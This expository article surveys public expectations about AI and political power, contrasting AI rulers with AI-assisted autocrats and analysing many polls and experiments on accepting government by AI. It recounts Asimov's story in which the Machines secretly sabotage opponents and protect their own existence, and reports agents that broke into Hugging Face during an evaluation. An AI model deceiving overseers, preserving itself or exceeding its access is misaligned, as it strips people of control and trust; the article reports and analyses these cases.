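# Will AI Become a Dictator or a Voice for Humanity? Public Expectations and the Arguments Behind Them

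## Three predictions about AI and political power, and where they come from

Governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) for routine work. Examples in *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?*, Francesco Nasi's (2025) review of research on AI and democracy, include Estonia's parliament transcribing its sittings, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies analysing documents, and the Chinese authorities conducting surveillance. It is far less settled how more capable AI will affect political power, and people who try to foresee this tend to make one of three predictions. The first is that AI will rule as a dictator or help someone else to do so. The second is that AI will gather the wishes of humanity and speak for everyone. The third is that rulers will use AI to manage their populations while still holding elections.

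The prediction that AI will become a dictator conflates two claims. One is about an *AI ruler*, an AI system that has the final say over public decisions. The other is about an *AI-assisted autocrat*, a person or small group that rules through obedient AI systems. An AI system can become a ruler only by taking power or by receiving it from people who deliberately hand it over, and writers debated a proposal to hand it over in 2026. An AI-assisted autocracy requires only an obedient AI system controlled by the wrong person.

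The difference matters because a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. If engineers learned to build AI that never disobeyed its owner, nobody would have to fear a machine seizing the government, but an owner with enough such machines would have a civil service and a police force that never refused an order. If the engineers instead built AI that refused to help cancel an election, a would-be autocrat would lose a tool, but whoever decided what the AI refuses would gain a small veto over government.

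One of the other two predictions is a *public voice*, a statement or decision by an AI that someone presents as the wish of a whole population. The other is a *managed election*, which rulers hold on schedule while controlling its result or its effect on policy. An AI-assisted autocrat may well hold managed elections, so the predictions of autocracy and managed elections can come true together.

### Terms

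Nasi uses the definition of "AI system" from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Today's chatbots run on *language models*, which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and write. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

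*Aligned AI* reliably does what someone intends, so the term is not very informative unless we specify whose intentions. Nasi describes alignment research as work to bring AI into line with human intentions and values, but human intentions include those of a dictator.

An *autocracy* is a government in which one person or a small group has the final say and the population has no regular means of removing them. In a *democracy*, the people choose those who govern and can vote them out. Most democracies are representative, and Nasi takes four principles of representative government from the political theorist Bernard Manin: recurring elections, some freedom for representatives to depart from their voters' wishes, free public opinion, and discussion before decisions. Because elections are only one of the four, a ruler can keep them while dismantling the other three.

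### Two stories by Isaac Asimov

Two short stories from the 1950s describe an AI ruler and an AI that speaks for the public in some detail. "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and "Franchise" in *If* in August 1955, according to their entries in the book catalogue Inventaire.

Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", collected in *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2052 (Deseret News, 2026). Powerful computers called the Machines plan the economy of a world at peace. Humans still hold every office. Stephen Byerley is World Co-ordinator, and executives appear free to ignore the Machines' advice. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a Spanish mercury mine yields less than it should. Byerley finds that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are behind one failure after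 another. He concludes that they are disobeying the Machines on purpose to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, who has spent her life working with robots, tells him that he has it backwards. She argues that whenever an executive departs from the advice, the Machine takes this into account and adjusts its next answer so that the same disobedience leads to the result it wanted. The Machines also follow a rule against harming humanity or letting it come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than losing the Machines, so they must protect themselves for humanity's sake. They therefore cause errors just large enough to make their opponents lose their posts, while harming those people as little as possible. They don't explain this because knowing it would make people unhappy.

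Calvin's Machines are aligned in the sense that they follow the rule their makers gave them, as they understand it. They still govern humanity through their control of the economy, though they never rebelled and hold no office. Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. Her answer is weaker than it sounds because the Machines, unlike the weather, have plans for people. On her own account, they might be leading people towards a caste society or a world of farms without telling them. She also admits that her explanation is a guess, and nobody in the story can check it.

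Asimov's story "Franchise", reprinted in *Robot Dreams*, describes an American election in 2008. A giant computer, Multivac, already holds most of the information it needs to decide every national, state and local contest. To gauge the public mood, it questions one person, Norman Muller, a department-store clerk in Bloomington, Indiana, chosen as the most representative American of the year. He answers questions for nearly three hours, including one about the price of eggs, while instruments record his blood pressure, heartbeat, skin conductivity and brain waves to measure how strongly he feels, not to detect lies. Multivac infers from his answers how the country would have voted, and Muller, who had dreaded the role, goes home proud.

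His father-in-law, Matthew, remembers real voting and does not want a machine telling him how he would have voted based on a stranger's opinion about tariffs. He might want to vote "cockeyed just for the pleasure of it", or not vote at all. Matthew's complaint would stand even if Multivac never erred, because a citizen whose vote is correctly predicted still has not authorised anything. Errors would also be hard to find, because Muller must sign a promise never to reveal the questions or his answers. In *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2017) saw the story as either a technocrat's dream or a dystopia. The arrangement also resembles a managed election, since the date, candidates and speeches remain but the public no longer takes part.

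### Putin, Musk and Harari

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He was holding an open lesson in the Yaroslavl Region that more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). David Meyer's report in the business press, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), put the remark in its headline. Putin also said that a monopoly would be strongly undesirable and that Russia would share its know-how, as the Associated Press reported in *Putin* (2017). GantNews reported that he compared this with Russia's sharing of nuclear technology. His much-quoted remark was about rivalry between countries. He did not suggest that an AI would govern anyone,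 and he did not explain how leading in a technology would allow one country to rule others.

In April 2018, in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Elon Musk warned first of people using AI to rule the world, then of AI itself ruling it. He said a company or small group that developed "godlike digital super-intelligence" could take over the world. He then said that an evil human dictator at least dies, but an AI would live forever, and the world would have "an immortal dictator" it could never escape. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* reports his remarks in that order. Jamie Ducharme's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018) combines the two warnings, so that whoever develops the superintelligence becomes the immortal dictator.

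Musk makes two different arguments, and they are easy to confuse. One is that a machine could destroy people without malice if they stood in the way of its goal, as road builders destroy an anthill. The other is that too few people would own the technology, and his remedy addresses this second problem. SmartCompany quotes him as saying that the "least scary future" he could think of was one in which AI had at least been "democratised". Spreading AI widely may stop one company from ruling, but it does not change the goals of a machine that would destroy people in its way.

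A year earlier, in 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had applied the argument about owners to Musk, with whom they had founded the AI company OpenAI. They warned him in an email that the structure under negotiation could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted by ABC News in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle any intellectual task a human can. In the same email, which Tech Emails reproduces in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they recalled Musk's own worry that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that worry, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

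The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the fullest argument of the three in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (*The Atlantic*, October 2018). He argued that people should fear AI because it will probably always obey its masters, not because it might rebel, as it does in science fiction. He described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With 20th-century technology, no central office could process everything it collected, which Harari counted among the reasons the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it learns better from more data. Harari therefore argued that a government that forced a billion people to hand over their DNA and medical records would outdo freer societies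 in medical research, and that concentrating information, once a weakness of dictatorships, might become an advantage.

Harari's argument depends mostly on the inference that better algorithms lead to better government, which he supports mainly with hypothetical examples. But a state can excel at genetics and still run its economy badly. He is also more cautious than his title, writing only that AI "may" swing the advantage towards dictatorship, and he proposes regulating who owns data to prevent this.

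Harari also predicted managed elections. In some countries, he wrote, "a facade of free choice and free voting" might remain while the public controlled less and less, because whoever learned to manipulate feelings cheaply and at scale could turn democratic politics into a puppet show. He also described how something like an AI ruler could emerge slowly. People would come to trust algorithms more than their own judgement and lose the ability to decide for themselves, which could happen even if the AI obeyed every order it received.

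### A scholarly typology

In academic work on the subject, Nasi describes three ways AI could affect the present crisis of democracy. AI could *exacerbate* the crisis by degrading public debate, helping to manipulate elections, strengthening authoritarian rule and widening inequalities of power. It could *alleviate* the crisis by improving public services and discussion and giving citizens new ways to take part. Or it could *overcome* the crisis, by which he means ending representative democracy in its current form.

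AI-assisted autocrats and managed elections both belong under "exacerbate". The public voice can belong under "alleviate" or "overcome", depending on its form. Software that finds points of agreement among citizens and passes them to a legislature alleviates the crisis, since the legislature still decides. César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" gives each citizen an AI delegate that votes as that person would. It could do away with the legislature, and Nasi places it under "overcome".

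Nasi writes little about AI rulers in his scholarly review, although the popular debate starts with them. He mentions technocratic rule as one possible successor to representative government, but he rejects the picture of a machine government out of *Terminator*, sets aside theoretical work on rule by algorithm, and describes "overcoming" mostly as a move towards direct democracy. He gives AI rulers little space partly because he chose to work from real cases, and in 2025 there was no such government to study. It makes sense to leave them out of a review of existing practice for that reason, but the lack of cases is a poor reason to think AI rule impossible.

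He concluded in 2025 that AI was on balance deepening the crisis, that its democratic uses were still unproven, and that an end to representative government looked distant. He warns that the studies he reviewed focus heavily on the United States and Europe, and that the same system can do good and harm at once. He also holds that the outcome depends as much on the surrounding society as on the technology. For example, a facial-recognition camera can improve a public service if the law protects privacy, but without that protection it can violate people's rights.

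### What each kind of evidence can show

Stories and warnings make a prediction clear enough to examine, but they don't show how likely it is. Polls show what people believe. If most people in a country told a pollster that they expected an AI dictator, politicians might act on that belief, but it would not make an AI dictator more likely. People can also expect something without accepting it, so a poll question about one doesn't measure the other.

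Harari's conclusion depends on AI remaining obedient and on central data giving rulers a decisive advantage, so a reader who doubts either premise need not accept the conclusion.

Experiments show an effect under set conditions. In a survey experiment, for instance, researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a scenario, then compare their answers to isolate the effect of what differs. But the participants are judging a paragraph about government by AI, which they have never lived under.

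Taiwan's government consulted thousands of citizens through Pol.is, a program that sorts opinions and identifies consensus, and used the results when writing new rules for the taxi company Uber. This case shows that the method can work for one regulation in one country, but not whether it could settle a national budget.

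## Polls on what people fear: AI in charge, or people in charge of AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 52% of American adults surveyed that month were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or operating websites, instead of only answering questions. The two fears roughly correspond to an AI-assisted autocrat and an AI ruler. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

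The match is rough because Quinnipiac did not specify which humans. The 52% may have been thinking of fraudsters, terrorists, a foreign army or their own president, and few of those could become autocrats. Someone in the 33% could have pictured an agent that shuts down a hospital by mistake rather than one that governs. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI, but the result shows only that more people picked that answer. Respondents had to choose one danger whether they were terrified of both or mildly uneasy about both.

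Quinnipiac found that most respondents distrusted the leaders of AI companies, with 45% having no trust in them at all and 29% not much. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These answers are closer to Harari's worry about the people who control obedient AI than to the fear that AI will rebel, although people can distrust an executive over jobs or privacy without expecting a dictatorship.

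### Losing control of AI

Pollsters have asked more often about AI escaping human control. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". The survey had a margin of error of 3.1 points. It found that 63% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

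These answers probably don't reflect settled forecasts. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least about a quarter of respondents must have called both predictions likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. The reported answers also don't include "not sure", which 13% had chosen one question earlier when asked about AI's effect on humanity, so people without an opinion apparently had to give one.

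Several later polls followed a security incident that made loss of control less hypothetical. According to an August 2026 account by METR, an evaluation organisation, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, were calling for slower development, so people polled that month had heard about the break-in and these calls at about the same time.

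The research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Asked what to do, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31% favoured continuing.

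In a CBS News poll published the same week (*Will AI harm humans?*), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development without stopping it.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

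"Human control" is ambiguous, however, because an autocrat who uses AI also keeps it under human control. A respondent who feared such an autocrat and one who feared AI taking over could both have answered "extremely important" while wanting different laws. The AP-NORC result is therefore strong evidence against public enthusiasm for an AI ruler, but almost no evidence of whom people would trust to control AI. On that question, about four in ten trusted neither the Democratic nor the Republican Party to handle AI.

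The break-in and the warnings did not visibly change opinion of AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% saying "too fast" in late September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% expected this in September. Opinion may already have been too negative for another alarming event to worsen it much. Whether fears about survival and loss of control grew is unclear, because pollsters worded those questions differently before and after the summer.

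Supporters of both parties are worried about AI, but Democrats are worried more intensely. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned, and 49% of Democrats were *very* concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. In *Politico*'s September poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk of destruction.

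Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was (YouGov, 2026). In AP-NORC's poll four months later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans agreed. Trump had by then spoken out against slowing down, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But two pollsters using different samples can get results that far apart even if opinion hasn't changed.

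### "Concerned", "likely" and "which worries you more"

Depending on the poll, between 22% and 73% of Americans appear to fear that AI will end humanity. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 22% agreed and half disagreed with a statement adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who holds that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters the same week, and 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 73% figure comes from another question in Quinnipiac's September poll. An older YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, summarised by MarketingProfs, falls between 22% and 73%.

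| Poll | When | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 Oct 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | Agreement that superintelligence, if built, would kill everyone | 22% agree |
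| *The Argument*, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 Sept 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

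Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can reasonably be "very concerned" about it, as most people would be about a flight with those odds. The phrase "could potentially threaten" also covers dangers that humanity would survive. Agreeing with Yudkowsky's statement required believing that everyone would certainly die, so someone who gave humanity a 50% chance of survival should have disagreed.

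Two polls that asked what was "likely" got very different results, even though the word calls for a judgement of probability. Yahoo and YouGov got 53% when they asked all adults about destruction, as one item in a list of dramatic predictions. *The Argument* got 27% when it asked registered voters about extinction, which is a stronger word. These differences might explain part of the gap, and so might how weakly people hold these opinions. Jain found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another figure from the same poll is that 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

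Quinnipiac asked whether humans or AI agents worry people more. The question ranks the two fears but doesn't measure how strong either one is, so a terrified country and a calm one could both produce the 52% to 33% result.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Quinnipiac's March question about harm and good gave no middle option, and 34% said AI would do more good. When Gallup (2026) asked about AI's effect on society and included an option for equal harm and good, 52% chose it and 39% chose more harm. Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys and reports that only 9% of Gallup's respondents chose the positive answer. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, so the negative lean of American opinion is much better established than any single percentage.

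Roser used only surveys that select respondents at random, such as Quinnipiac's calls to randomly generated telephone numbers. He left out panels that anyone can join. In one such poll, he notes, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did. YouGov pays people who sign up to its panel, so its figures deserve more caution than those from Quinnipiac or AP-NORC. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research on public attitudes, warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

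### Power in few hands

None of these questions mentions a dictator or a small group taking control of a country. Judging how much people fear an AI-assisted autocrat therefore means relying on questions about particular people or organizations that control AI, which are imperfect substitutes.

Pollsters most often measure confidence in institutions. Pew found in 2026 that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. These numbers shouldn't be counted as evidence that people fear tyranny, because people with nearly opposite worries would both report low confidence in the government. Some may think it is too slow or ignorant to regulate AI, while others may think it will use AI to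 rule without limits.

An Economist/YouGov poll on 6–9 March 2026 asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the US military uses their tools, or whether the military should be able to use them however it wants. Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24% (YouGov, 2026). Such restrictions would give companies a small veto over government. A Republican was president at the time, so the poll cannot show whether either party's supporters would keep their view under a president from the other party.

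That same month, Quinnipiac asked about surveillance, which an AI-assisted autocrat would depend on. Americans split almost evenly, with 45% supporting the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44% opposing it. Opposition was much higher among adults born after 1996 (58%) than among baby boomers (36%). The phrase "for security purposes" probably raised support, since it gives a reason for the surveillance without mentioning who would be watched. Support was lower for letting the military use AI to select targets, with 36% in favor and 51% opposed.

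Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 64% of respondents in an international survey worried about AI content and bots manipulating elections. The figure covers foreign interference and dishonest campaigning as well as manipulation by a government, which can also control an election without bots.

### Differences between countries

Most of these polls are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a study released in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many said they were very anxious about scenarios in which AI "takes control". Misuse by bad actors was also among the most common fears,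 so people outside the United States worry about both AI itself and the people who use it.

People in richer countries tended to be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by the widest margin in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Optimists had the largest lead in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the pessimism to the threat to office jobs in rich countries and the optimism to hopes of economic growth. If that is right, national averages mostly reflect how people expect AI to affect their incomes and are a poor guide to how much they fear for their political freedom.

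Trust follows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that people in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic about AI and trusted their own governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Yet people see the United States and China as the leaders in AI. Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reported from the Public First survey that China was overtaking the United States as the perceived AI superpower in much of the world. Many people therefore expect the strongest AI to belong to a government they would not choose to oversee it.

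### An experiment on who should write the rules

In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested whether people would rather have governments or companies regulate AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people compare packages of features instead of giving an opinion on each one separately. The polling company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education.

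Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), who made them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

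A computer combined the features at random, so across thousands of choices, proposals made by governments were just as likely as those made by firms to favour safety or apply internationally. If people chose the government proposals more often, the difference had to come from who made them. The method also makes people trade one aim against another, which they can avoid when a pollster asks about each aim separately.

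Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but they preferred governments over firms by only about 3 points.

The design makes both gaps look smaller than they would in a direct contest. Three features with two options each give eight possible proposals. No pair contained two identical proposals, so each had seven possible rivals, three of which had the same kind of maker. In those pairs, about 43% of the total, people weren't choosing between a government and a company. A 3-point gap overall therefore implies that people chose the government's proposal about 53% of the time when it faced a company's. The same calculation gives about 60% for safety, so even that preference was moderate, and the preference for public authority was slight.

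The preference also varied by country. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not find that people on the left favoured government regulation more than people on the right, though they had expected to. Richer and better-educated respondents in managerial or professional jobs favoured governments more strongly than others did.

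People had no clear preference between governments and firms to write the rules for AI in the workplace, but they favoured governments for policing and warfare, the two areas where obedient AI would be most useful to an autocrat. This doesn't necessarily mean they were naive, because the experiment was about who drafts the rules and did not specify who commands the police. Respondents also could not ask for a court or an elected assembly to check the rule-makers. The single option "government authorities" covered both ministries answerable to a parliament in Berlin and ministries answerable to the Communist Party in Beijing.

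## Surveys on whether people would accept government by AI

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between governments and companies as rule-makers. Other researchers have asked about an AI that makes public decisions itself, and their results seem to contradict each other. In some surveys most people rate AI above their politicians, while in others most want humans to make every important decision.

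### Surveys that suggest openness

The highest figure is 58%, the share of people who trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports this result from seven rounds of online surveys, covering more than 6,000 people, by a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project. In each round, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

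*A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports, under a heading about trusting chatbots, that people thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. That is a judgment about competence, so "trust" may be the wrong word for what the 58% expressed. Agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, but in Round 9, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that only 36.6% agreed. If the 58% comes from the same question, agreement had fallen by more than a third by then. If it comes from a different question, the two figures can't be compared, and the 58% doesn't measure how many people think AI would decide better.

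Two older European surveys also seemed to show openness to government by AI, before ChatGPT introduced most people to language models in late 2022. Spain's IE University polled about 2,500 adults in January 2019. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for decisions about governing their country, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*. However, *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) gives the wording as "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country", which does not mention politicians. Someone could favour that and still want politicians to make most decisions.

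In 2021 the same university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some of their national parliamentarians with an AI that had access to their data. It found that 51% of Europeans were in favour. Protothema reported this under the headline *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*, which omits that only some MPs would be replaced. Support reached 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% of Britons were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were opposed. The national figures are rough because the survey averaged about 250 people per country, but a gap as wide as the one between Spain and Britain is unlikely to be due to chance.

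### Surveys that suggest refusal

Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked just over 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI laboratories describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported in November that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. At least 9% therefore wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject living in a world run by AI, perhaps because they were unsure about it.

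*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called an earlier Blue Rose report a Democratic Party messaging document because the report's stated aim, on its last slide, was to find which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". That is a good reason to check whether other researchers find the same result before relying on Blue Rose's exact percentages.

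In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers from 990 Britons and 2,117 Japanese whom they surveyed through online panels in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI in politics from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). Support for AI helping parliamentarians to take better decisions averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan.

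On average, people surveyed by Pickering and colleagues disliked the idea of AI helping parliamentarians, and they disliked the idea of AI replacing them more. Even help scored below 3, the middle of the scale, in both countries. Almost half of the Britons gave help the lowest possible score, and nearly four in five gave that score to replacement. These results support Pickering and colleagues' conclusion that the public rejects AI as a substitute for its representatives, but not their conclusion that it accepts AI as an aid. The averages leave out anyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know". About a quarter of the original British sample is missing, probably including many people with no firm view.

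People can refuse an AI even when they consider it more competent. Ludovika University of Public Service's *What do Hungarians think about artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports that most respondents thought AI had greater legal knowledge than humans. Yet only 15% would choose an AI judge that ruled within a day and allowed no appeal, while 78% would choose a human judge who took up to a year and allowed an appeal. This question can't show whether people objected to the AI or to losing the appeal. But only 17.6% were willing to entrust court decisions in general to AI, so the missing appeal probably made little difference.

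### Experiments on sharing decisions with AI

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere, Van Severen and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in Britain on how much weight people think AI should have in public decisions. According to Gudiño and colleagues, more than 60% of the respondents would approve of an arrangement in which AI had 25% of the weight and politicians 75%. Approval did not mean that they favored an equal role for AI, since participants wanted it to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts, and preferred it to advise these people rather than decide alone. They found AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

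A quarter of the weight may also give an AI more power than it seems to. Suppose a parliament has 100 votes and an AI casts 25 of them as a block. A proposal the AI backs needs 26 of the 75 human votes to pass, just over a third, while one it opposes needs 51, more than two-thirds. The AI would decide every question on which the human members were fairly evenly divided, and those are usually the questions people fight elections over. The same arithmetic would apply to the AI seats IE University asked about. Nothing suggests that respondents had considered this before they answered.

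In Britain, 69% opposed the AI seats, while more than 60% supported the 25% share. The surveys used different samples in different years, but the proposals also differed in what people stood to lose. IE University's proposal removed human representatives from parliament. Under the one Haesevoets and colleagues tested, politicians kept most of the weight, and people could approve it without losing their MP.

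Researchers who study why people accept decisions often distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is about whether people have a say, throughput legitimacy about whether the process is open and fair, and output legitimacy about whether the results are good. Haesevoets and colleagues found that people thought AI added less legitimacy than human decision-makers did, and that most of what it added was output legitimacy. People could therefore believe that an AI produces good results and still feel that they had no say.

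In an experiment with 572 people, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants considered the existing arrangement, politicians alone, the most open to citizens. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, participants judged AI alone to be illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported human decision-makers.

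AI can also help people accept decisions that it does not make. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) studied "losers' consent", people's willingness to accept an outcome as fair when they don't get their way. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy questions, and a display showed these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and understood other people's views better. This is evidence that people accept defeat more readily after hearing from the other side, not that they would accept decisions made by an AI.

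### Distrust of politicians

One explanation for the clash is that people who rate AI highly are mainly complaining about politicians. Diego Rubio, who directed the IE University centre behind the 2019 survey, linked its result to growing mistrust of governments. If a survey asks which they trust more, someone who would rate chatbots four out of ten for trust and representatives two would choose chatbots, despite not trusting either very much.

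The order of questions can matter too. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes asking people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. Participants were randomly assigned to consider either AI recruitment or human recruiters first. Those who considered AI first judged human recruiters more harshly. A survey that asks about chatbots and politicians side by side could have a similar effect.

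If distrust also made people want AI to govern, support for AI should be highest among those who most disliked their government. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) reports a survey of 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. Right-wing respondents rated their warmth towards the government at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 among centrists and left-wingers. On a scale from 1 to 6, support for using AI in government decisions averaged 2.85 on the right and 3.14 in the centre and on the left.

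This difference is in the direction the explanation predicts, but it is small. It is about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), compared with about 1.4 for warmth towards the government. Both groups' support for AI was below 3.5, the middle of the scale. Part of the difference may also have another cause, since Gur and colleagues expected the left to be more open to new technology under any government.

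The British and Japanese results suggest the opposite. In Britain, support for AI that helps parliamentarians rose by about 0.1 points for each step on a seven-step scale of trust in government, so the most trusting people scored about 0.6 points higher than the least trusting. Trust made no detectable difference to British views on replacing politicians with AI. In Japan, people who trusted the government were more favourable to both uses. Perhaps people who distrust the government are less favourable because they assume it would control the AI.

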